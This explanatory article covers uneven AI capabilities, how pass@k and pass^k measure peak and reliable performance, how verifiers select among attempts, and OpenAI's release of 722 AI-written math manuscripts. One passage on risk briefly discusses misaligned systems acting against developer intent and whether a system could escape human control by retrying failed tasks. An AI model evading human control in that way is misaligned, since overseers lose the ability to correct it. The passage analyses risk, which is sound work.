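# Peak versus reliable performance in judging uneven AI capabilities

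## Uneven abilities and uneven attempts

General-purpose AI systems include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models are programs that learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and developers then trained them to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. General-purpose systems are uneven in two ways. They do far better at some tasks than at others, in a pattern that people find hard to anticipate. Their results also vary between attempts, so the same system may solve a task the first time and fail at it the second.

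A test score usually mixes uneven abilities with uneven attempts. A system that scores 41 percent on a set of puzzles may solve the same 41 percent every time and never the rest, or it may have a 41 percent chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt. Both systems average 41 percent, but only the first has fixed gaps in what it can do.

### Unevenness between tasks

The usual word for the first kind of unevenness is "jagged". It comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment that first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. The researchers gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, who were randomly assigned to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with AI completed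 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better results. On one further task, which seemed about as hard as the others, they were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution than colleagues without AI. The researchers had chosen that task because it was beyond the model's abilities, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist in ordinary consulting work, but not how common they are.

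In *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post of July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied the word to the models themselves rather than to people working with AI. He observed that models able to solve complex mathematics problems could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger, and that models able to identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers could not see whether two circles overlapped. In people, he added, such abilities mostly improve together from birth to adulthood. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that three minutes after the post, Ethan Mollick, one of the consulting study's authors, replied with a link to the study, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

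Specific examples of uneven abilities date quickly. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reported that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 had gone, but that newer ones had appeared. For example, chatbots advised walking to a repair shop 50 metres away when the errand was to take the car there. Abilities were still uneven in February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listed counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work among the weaknesses of leading systems.

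People's abilities are also uneven, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a jagged profile as one whose peaks and valleys differ markedly from those of people. For each task, the paper subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation (the typical spread of human scores), capping extreme values. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results across tasks, so a system that beat people by the same number of standard deviations on every task would have an index of zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91, so it was better on both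 tests and less jagged. Two tests are enough only to illustrate the method.

The index represents each task by a single score, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41 percent on the visual puzzles, and doesn't record how that score came about. The idea of jaggedness assumes that a system's weaknesses are lasting. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write of systematic differences between tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds the same assumption into an economic model, in which tasks lie along a line and the system knows the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. Errors are small near a known point and large in the middle of a wide gap. But the system in this model always gives the same answer to a given question, so all of its unevenness lies between tasks. A real user who gets a correct answer and then a confident error on a similar question cannot tell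 whether the second question fell into a gap or the second attempt just went badly.

### Unevenness between attempts

An attempt here is one complete, independent try at a task from a fresh start. Attempts differ partly because most systems choose their words with some randomness. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T, the temperature, is a setting the operator chooses. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service agent faces a refund dispute. (An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through software tools, read the results and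 decide what to do next.) Four possible next steps have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which give these rounded probabilities:

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order first in about 64 percent of attempts. Each token the model draws becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next scores, so one different token can change everything after it. In a conversation this may change only the wording, but in an agent's work it can lead to a different database query, different data and a different decision.

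Answers often still vary between runs at temperature zero, even though the software then always takes the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published with the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the best-known explanation. Computers keep only so many digits of a number and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The scores for one user's next token therefore shift in their last digits with the number of other people using the service. When two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the software picks.

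He asked an open model to tell him something about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The corrected software is slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 42 with the better of two corrected versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces similar differences to the type and number of processors, and finds that arithmetic with more digits nearly removes them. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still described batch effects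 as large enough to distort benchmark results.

Conditions outside an agent can also change its results from one run to the next. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, found three such conditions in its logs. A test server had sometimes not finished starting when the agent first called it, so the agent saw an error and tried to fix something that was not broken. Commands sometimes ran past a 60-second limit. The computer also did not always list files in the same order, which changed the file that the agent edited first. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) adds slow pages and temporary server errors for agents that browse the web, and notes that two runs can get nearly the same overall score but succeed at different tasks.

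Which cause matters most seems to depend on the set-up. *WatchPoint* attributes the differences between runs to the tools, not to sampling. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, resets the software to the same state before each run and still finds large differences, which it attributes to sampling. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the causes one by one. They ran three agents at temperature zero on software free of the batch effect. Each agent still solved fewer tasks in all three attempts than it solved on average, so the outcomes of some tasks still varied. Vague instructions were also a cause, because an agent that interprets a request differently from one attempt to the next will sometimes interpret it differently from the grader. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what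 counted as success raised the share of tasks that an agent running on GPT-5 solved in all three attempts from 45 to 58 percent.

The success probability, p, is the share of attempts at a given task that would succeed if the system tried it very many times under fixed conditions. The tester fixes the model, the instructions, the tools, the temperature and the time allowed, but random draws, rounding, server load and network conditions can still vary. If the tester could hold those constant too, every attempt would end the same way and p could only be 0 or 1. So p depends on the whole setup, not just the model. In the experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, switching to temperature zero raised the average success rate of two agents and lowered that of the third.

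### One failure, two explanations

Suppose a museum asks an agent to search 300 catalogue entries for a painting that appears twice under different titles. One entry gives the dimensions in centimetres and the other in inches. The agent wrongly reports that there are no duplicates.

The museum could receive the same wrong report for different reasons. One explanation is that the system never converts units when it compares entries, so every attempt will miss the match and p = 0. Another is that it converts them nine times in ten, so p = 0.9, but this time it happened to sort the titles first, found none alike and stopped.

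The failure is some evidence for the first explanation, since a failure is certain if p = 0 and has one chance in ten if p = 0.9. A museum that found the two equally plausible beforehand should now think the first ten times as likely. But if the system had done well on similar jobs, and the museum had started at ten to one in favour of the second explanation, the failure only brings the odds to even. A second independent failure would move them to ten to one for the first. One genuine success would rule it out. (It would not establish the second, because p might be 0.3.)

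What the museum should do next depends on which is right. If p = 0, running the agent again is a waste of money, and the museum needs a better system or a tool that converts units. If p = 0.9, the agent has the ability, and a second run will probably find the painting. But at that rate, if a hundred museums each relied on a single unchecked run, about ten would end up with wrong catalogues.

*SaaS-Bench* reports results close to both cases. On a task of processing expense claims, Alibaba's model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs. *SaaS-Bench* takes Doubao's result as a sign of a fixed failing. It may well be, but a system that did well on 30 percent of its attempts would still do badly three times in a row about a third of the time.

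### Two measures and two kinds of risk

Peak performance is what a system achieves when only its best attempt counts, while reliable performance is what it achieves when every attempt must succeed. Even with p = 0.9, the museum's agent has only about a 35 percent chance of succeeding in all of ten attempts, though it will almost certainly succeed at least once.

The distinction matters for safety because AI can cause harm in different ways. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do deliberate harm, as when a hacker uses one to attack a power station. Autonomy risk is the risk that a system causes harm by acting on its own, either by error or in pursuit of aims its operators did not intend. Autonomy risk combines two categories that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: mistakes, such as when an agent running a power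 grid overloads a line without knowing it needs repair, and misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, which include unreliability and loss of control.

As a first guess, peak performance matters for misuse, since an attacker can discard failed attempts, and reliable performance matters for autonomy, since an agent working alone has nobody to discard them for it. The risk from autonomy also depends on the kind of gaps in the system's abilities. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may pose less risk of escaping human control than a smooth one, because it needs people to help it with the tasks it can't do. That is reassuring if the system never solves those tasks (p = 0). If it solves them on one attempt in three, it may manage without help by trying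 again, at least where it can recognise a failure and the failure does no lasting damage.

How much of the apparent unevenness in an AI system's abilities comes from variation between attempts? For a given risk, is peak or reliable performance the more relevant measure?

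## Success once, success on average and success every time

Three measures summarise how often a system succeeds. For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, which is p. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. If p = 0.6, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99 percent of the time, but all five will succeed only 8 percent of the time.

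For a set of tasks, each measure is averaged across the tasks. Pass@1 is then the ordinary benchmark score, averaged over repeated runs. When k = 1, the three measures are equal. As k rises, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. For a given number of attempts, pass@k therefore measures peak performance and pass^k measures reliable performance.

### Origins

Pass@k comes from research on models that write computer programs. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, generating k programs per problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed its unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its output with the right one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 short programming problems with unit tests to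 evaluate it. Scores computed by the 2019 method can vary a lot by chance, so they generated 200 programs per problem and estimated pass@k from all of them, for k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one program each and 70.2 percent with 100.

Chen and colleagues printed three of the problems with Codex's success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts at each, Codex would almost certainly solve the first two and have a 39 percent chance of solving the third. This measure suits programming because unit tests identify the program that works. Without such a verifier, a user may have a correct answer among 100 but no way to find it.

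Pass^k came three years later, from work on customer service, where a customer sees every failure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that look up and change records in the database of a shop or an airline. The agent has to follow a written policy while talking to a customer played by another language model. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. The simulated customer words the same request differently each time, so pass^k measures whether the agent copes with those differences. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, succeeded in 61 percent of its attempts at the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent.

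### Estimating the measures from a few attempts

The exact value of p is unknown, so a tester has to work from the number of successes, c, in n attempts at a task. The obvious method is to substitute the observed rate, c/n, for p in the formulas. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832.

The estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced gives a different answer. Imagine writing the 10 results on cards and dealing a hand of 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible hands, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Seven of the cards are failures, so C(7, 5) = 21 hands contain nothing but failures. The other 231 contain at least one success, and 231/252 = 0.917. In general, the estimate of pass@k is

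1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by the share of hands that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With three successes in ten attempts, no set of five attempts can be all successes, so the estimated pass^5 is 0. The estimated pass^2 is 0.067, because 3 of the 45 possible pairs are both successes. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages the estimates for each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, explains pass@k as the share of tasks that would be solved at least once if k of the ten attempts at each task were picked at random.

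Both estimators are unbiased, so if the tester repeated the whole test many times, the estimates would average out at the true value. Any 5 of the 10 attempts, chosen before the test begins, are five independent attempts, so the chance that they include a success is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^5. The pass@k estimator averages over all 252 such sets. The sets overlap, but overlap does not change the expected value of an average, so the estimator's expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^5. The same argument works for pass^k.

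The naive formula samples recorded attempts with replacement, so one attempt can appear several times in a sample of k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that reusing a recorded attempt is not the same as making a new one. The repeats produce too many samples in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, so on average the formula underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

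The naive formula is too low on average, even though 0.832 is the right answer if p is 0.3. A system with p = 0.3 gets exactly three successes in ten only about a quarter of the time. Over all its possible results, the unbiased estimator averages 0.832, while the naive formula averages only 0.760. For pass^5, the naive formula averages 0.011, more than four times the true value of 0.0024. Chen and colleagues found that the gap for pass@k does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. With the naive formula, a system's pass@k can therefore seem to improve merely because the tester made more attempts.

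Researchers still use both the unbiased and the naive estimator. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, uses the unbiased estimator for pass@k. For pass^k, it averages the naive estimate (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n attempts. If an agent solved a task in 15 of its 20 attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 0.19 and the naive estimate is 0.24.

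A worse mistake is to count unit tests instead of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that a single program passed. A program that passes four of its ten tests is one failed attempt, yet this method gives it a pass@5 of 0.976. In simulated data, the method gave three agents scores between 0.96 and 0.98, when the correct estimates were 0.125 for one and 0 for the other two.

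Even the right estimator needs n to be at least k, so ten attempts cannot give a pass@100 estimate. If every attempt failed, the estimate of pass@k is 0 for any k, but as Milletarì and Kundu note, that does not prove that p is 0.

### Equal averages, different systems

Suppose that model A always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the rest, while model B solves each task 60 percent of the time.

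| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The models have the same average score but fail in different ways. Model A's failures are persistent, meaning that they recur on every attempt, so extra attempts don't help. Model B's failures are intermittent, so it solves nearly every task at least once in five attempts but hardly any task all five times.

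A common error is to calculate pass^k from the average alone, as if every task had the same p. A blog post, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), takes an agent that handles 70 percent of flight-rebooking requests correctly and cubes 0.7 to get a pass^3 of 34.3 percent. That is right if the agent has a 70 percent chance on every request, but if it always handles the same 70 percent and never the others, its pass^3 is 70 percent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide, makes a similar calculation for a success rate of 75 percent and adds that by k = 10 pass@k approaches 100 percent while pass^k falls to 0. That is the general trend for tasks with p between 0 and 1 (though 0.75^10 is still 6 percent), but it does not hold for a benchmark that includes tasks the agent always or never solves. Model A, for example, would score 60 percent on both measures for any k.

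Raising the average score to the power k understates pass^k unless p is the same for every task. A graph of p^k against p curves upwards, so when p varies between tasks, the easy tasks raise the average of p^k by more than the hard ones lower it. The matching shortcut, 1 − (1 − average)^k, overstates pass@k. For GPT-4o on the shop's tasks, 0.61^8 is about 2 percent, but Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of just under 25 percent.

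Newer systems show the same pattern. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out multi-step work in software products, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 had the best average score:

| Kimi-K3 on E-Bench | Calculated from the average | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Average over three attempts | | 74% |
| Pass@3 | 98% | 88% |
| Pass^3 | 40% | 59% |

The measured scores are much closer together than the calculated ones because p differs from task to task. Kimi-K3 solved 59 percent of the tasks on all three attempts, 29 percent on one or two, and 12 percent on none.

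The cube of the average is still useful as the chance of succeeding at three different tasks drawn at random from a large set, and models A and B are equally good by that measure. The blog post describes three consecutive requests to an airline's agent. If those come from three unrelated customers, the chance that all three get what they asked for is 34.3 percent. Pass^3 is instead the chance that the agent would handle one customer's request correctly in all three of three attempts.

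### When two models must swap ranks

As k grows, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero for any task with p above 0, so pass@k approaches the share of tasks that the system has any chance of solving. Pass^k approaches the share of tasks with p equal to 1, because p^k shrinks towards zero for any smaller p. Model A stays at 60 percent on both measures, while model B approaches 100 percent on pass@k and 0 percent on pass^k.

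Neither limit is a sensible standard for a real system. A system with p = 0.999 on every task would have a pass^1000 of only 37 percent. At the other extreme, *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model got every problem right at least once, but so would random guessing among those 30 values.

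When k = 2, pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1, because 1 − (1 − p)^2 + p^2 = 2p. Counting gives the same result. If two attempts earn one point when at least one succeeds and another point when both do, their total is the number of successes, which averages 2p. So if two models have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 has a lower pass^2 by the same amount. For example, model A scores 60 percent on both pass@2 and pass^2, while model B scores 84 and 36 percent, and both pairs add up to 120.

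For larger k the sum is no longer fixed, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues proved in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (October 2026) that the models must still swap ranks under one further condition. Their result concerns a curve that shows, for each threshold t between 0 and 1, the share of tasks on which p is at least t. Model A's curve is flat at 60 percent. Model B's stays at 100 percent until t reaches 0.6, then drops to zero. The area under each curve equals the model's pass@1, which is 0.6 for both.

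If two models have equal areas and their curves cross only once, the model whose curve is higher at low thresholds does at least as well on pass@k for every k, and the other does at least as well on pass^k for every k. Apart from ties, which model is better depends only on whether one success is enough or every attempt has to succeed.

This is because pass@k and pass^k are also areas under this curve, but with some thresholds weighted more than others. Dragoi and colleagues showed that pass@k gives threshold t a weight of k(1 − t)^(k−1), which is greatest near 0. The same reasoning gives a weight of k × t^(k−1) for pass^k, which is greatest near 1. Model B leads by 40 points at thresholds from 0 to 0.6, and model A leads by 60 points from 0.6 to 1. Without weights, the two leads have the same area, 0.24, and cancel out. The extra weight on low thresholds therefore puts B ahead on pass@k,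 while the extra weight on high thresholds puts A ahead on pass^k.

Equal averages are not enough without the single-crossing condition. Suppose model C has p = 0.4 on 80 percent of tasks and p = 0.9 on the rest, while model D has p = 0.6 on 80 percent and p = 0.1 on the rest. Both average 50 percent, but C has both the higher pass@3 (83 percent versus 80) and the higher pass^3 (20 percent versus 17). Their curves cross twice, so the result doesn't apply to them.

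Faghih and colleagues define p over different wordings of a question rather than repeated attempts at one wording, but the mathematics is the same. In their experiments, about half of the pairs of models with nearly equal averages swapped ranks at k = 5.

### What k and the conditions leave open

A model can score 90 percent on pass@100 by always solving nine tasks in ten and never solving the tenth, or by solving each task about once in 44 attempts. Its pass@1 would be 90 percent in the first case and about 2 percent in the second. One value of k is therefore a poor summary, and a comparison can depend on which value the tester picks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies training that rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Such training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, so the paper gives scores for k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

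The best temperature can also depend on k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and pass@100 needs only one to work. Picking the best temperature for each k is reasonable for finding out what the model can do, but the resulting scores come from two differently configured systems and don't reflect a single set of success probabilities.

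Researchers use different settings to estimate pass@k. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses eight attempts at a temperature of 0.6 and excludes the least likely tokens. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) uses 16 attempts at a temperature of 1 and excludes no tokens. Even on the same problems, a difference between two such scores might come from the settings rather than the models.

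Evaluations of agents have more conditions to state. Yao and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 actions, so an agent that needed more failed. GPT-4o's success rate on the airline's tasks fell from 33 to 11 percent when they left the airline's policy out of its instructions. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, also include among these conditions the format of the instructions and the files present at the start.

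Jiang and colleagues ran the same Anthropic model under two different agent names in its instructions, a seemingly trivial difference, and its pass@5 was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. They used only ten tasks, so trouble with two of them could account for the whole gap. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording the task also affects results. Five attempts at five different wordings usually gave a higher chance of at least one success than five attempts at one wording, but a lower chance of five successes.

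According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails all of 100 attempts, the usual cause is a broken task, not an incapable agent. For example, the instructions may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the test checks for it in one particular folder. Even an agent that writes scripts well may have a p close to 0 on such a task.

The k in pass@k also does not show how much work went into each attempt. Ten attempts of five minutes and ten attempts of five hours both give a pass@10. Someone who reads only that a system has a pass@10 of 80 percent cannot tell how long each attempt took, whether the system had a web browser, or how precisely the tester worded the tasks, so they cannot tell what ten attempts of their own would achieve.

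## Choosing the best attempt: best-of-n sampling and hand-picked demonstrations

Unlike pass@k, best-of-n sampling includes the work of finding the successful attempt. A selector picks one of n attempts, and only that attempt counts. The success rate would reach pass@n if the selector always found a successful attempt when there was one, but would stay at pass@1 if it picked at random, however large n was. Most real selectors perform somewhere in between, though some can do worse than chance.

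### Ways of choosing

For computer programs, the usual selector is a set of unit tests, and the user keeps a program that passes all of them. But the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that sorts customers' names may pass every test and still crash on an empty list if no test includes one.

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. Lean, which dates from 2013, is a proof assistant, a program that reads a theorem and its proof as computer code and accepts the proof only if every step follows logically. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a remedy for a bottleneck in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result.

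Lean checks the proof of the statement in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the software, gives a faulty two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the two-line version also covers 0³ + 0³ = 0³ and is false. This error is harmless because a false statement has no proof for Lean to accept. But an error can also turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

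Such slips, easy to spot in a short statement, are hard to spot in a long one. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the theorem's terms. According to the post, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a kind of fault that can let it accept an invalid proof. Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and checking it for the post had to wait until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

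When no exact test exists, developers can train a second model to score the answers and keep the one with the highest score. A learned scorer may work well with a few attempts and badly with many. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers are right and score 8 out of 10. Nearly all the wrong answers score 5 or less, but one answer in 1,000 scores 9 because the scorer misses its error. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is then right 65 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 is right 90 percent of the time. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 is right only 37 percent of the time, because a set that large usually includes at least one of the flawed answers that outscore every right one.

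Majority voting needs no second model. The user asks the same question many times and takes the most common answer, so the answers must be short enough to compare, such as numbers or dates. It works only if the right answer is more common than any other single answer. A right answer that comes up 30 percent of the time will win easily if the wrong answers are all different. But if a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 percent, majority voting picks the right answer only about 25 percent of the time with 11 attempts and about 2 percent of the time with 101. A single attempt is right 40 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of 101 attempts is right (pass@101) is practically 100 percent.

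Laboratory tests can show whether a molecule does what its designer wanted, but each one takes time and money, so n has to be fairly small. Human experts can judge things that no program can, such as whether a proof's argument is new, but they are slow, and one of the mathematical papers discussed below is 199 pages long. An expert who can read only a few such papers gains little from a model that can write thousands, unless something else filters them first.

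### Repeated sampling with and without a good test

The best-known study of repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), measured coverage, which is the same as pass@k. One test was SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to change the code of open-source software to fix real problems reported by users. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system at the time. Each tenfold increase in attempts often raised coverage by roughly the same number of percentage points.

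On SWE-bench Lite, the successful attempt is identified by running tests that human programmers wrote when they fixed the original problem. A programmer with a new bug has no such tests and would have to write some or read through the candidate fixes.

Brown and colleagues also tested selection methods on mathematical word problems without an automatic check. The coverage of Meta's Llama 3 models rose above 95 percent with 10,000 attempts, but majority voting and learned scorers stopped improving after a few hundred. A right answer was nearly always among the attempts, but these methods did not reliably select it. Models have improved enormously since 2024, so the scores are out of date. However good the model is, producing a right answer does not guarantee selecting it, though a better model leaves less for the selector to do.

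### How far to trust an accepted answer

Most verifiers make two kinds of mistake: they reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer (its true-positive rate) and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one (its false-positive rate). An attempt is right and gets accepted with probability p·t. It is wrong and gets accepted with probability (1 − p)·f. So the chance that an accepted answer is right is

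p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a hard task has p = 0.01 and a verifier accepts every right answer (t = 1) and one wrong answer in 20 (f = 0.05). Of 10,000 attempts, about 100 will be right, and the verifier will accept all of them. It will also accept about 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or 17 percent, will be right.

More attempts do not raise this figure. A million attempts would give 100 times as many right answers and 100 times as many accepted wrong ones, in the same proportion. If the user stops at the first answer that passes, the chance that it is right is again 17 percent. Extra attempts only make it more likely that something will pass:

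| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right (pass@n) | First accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

The last column counts cases where nothing passes as failures. With 1,000 attempts, the system almost certainly produces a right answer and the user almost certainly accepts an answer, but the accepted answer is wrong five times in six.

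A better verifier helps much more. If the user puts every accepted answer through a second test, equally good and independent of the first, only one wrong answer in 400 passes both, and an accepted answer is right 80 percent of the time. But the second test has to make different mistakes, since two sets of unit tests that both omit the empty list are no better than one. If f is 0, every accepted answer is right, no matter how small p is. A low t is then a much smaller problem, because a user who throws away a right answer can make more attempts until another one comes along.

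A better model helps too. With the same verifier, an accepted answer is right 69 percent of the time if p = 0.1 and 95 percent if p = 0.5. This limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one by making more attempts, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They studied two sets of short programming problems with incomplete unit tests, including the 164 that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex. The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the more often its programs passed the tests but were wrong. They concluded that no number of attempts would let a weak enough model match a strong one's single attempt.

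Stroebl and colleagues also found that extra attempts can do harm. When wrong programs had a downside for the user, the best number of attempts was often below ten. One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the same verifier checks answers to an easy task with p = 0.5 and a hard task with p = 0.01. If the model makes one attempt at each, the answers that pass are right 87 percent of the time, because most of them belong to the easy task. If it keeps trying until both tasks have an accepted answer, those answers are right 95 percent of the time on the easy task and 17 percent on the hard one, for an average of 56 percent. Repeated attempts add the most accepted answers on hard tasks, where those answers are least likely to be right, and always wrong if p = 0.

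This is consistent with *Large Language Monkeys*. With an exact test, repeated attempts turn a small chance of success into a large one. If the test sometimes accepts wrong answers, repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong answer will pass.

### The 722 manuscripts

The largest recent case of selection comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The results include a proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a narrowing sliver of the region where those zeros might lie.

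In this release, OpenAI mostly selected among problems rather than among attempts at the same problem. It said that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The zeta function result was an exception. The release therefore resembles a benchmark of 4,000 tasks for which only the successes are published, with a score of 372 out of 4,000, or 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63 percent of the 372 as complete solutions and another 27 percent as solutions to special cases. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6 percent of the problems the model tried. Either rate is extraordinary for famous questions that mathematicians had failed to solve for years.

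As with any average score, only repeated runs on the same list could show whether the model would solve the same 372 problems each time or a largely different set.

When most attempts fail, the check has to be very strict. If 9 percent of attempts gave a real result and a checker accepted all of those and 5 percent of the rest, about a third of the published results would be wrong. For 99 percent of published results to be right, the checker could accept only about one failed attempt in 1,000.

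Lean can meet that standard, and about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. For the zeta function result, Leech and colleagues note that the statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's own definition, which leaves little room for a mismatch. But a manuscript can include code without Lean having checked its main result. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, and the post suggests that OpenAI may simply have published before some of the code was complete.

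More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The day after releasing the manuscripts, the company withdrew three, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

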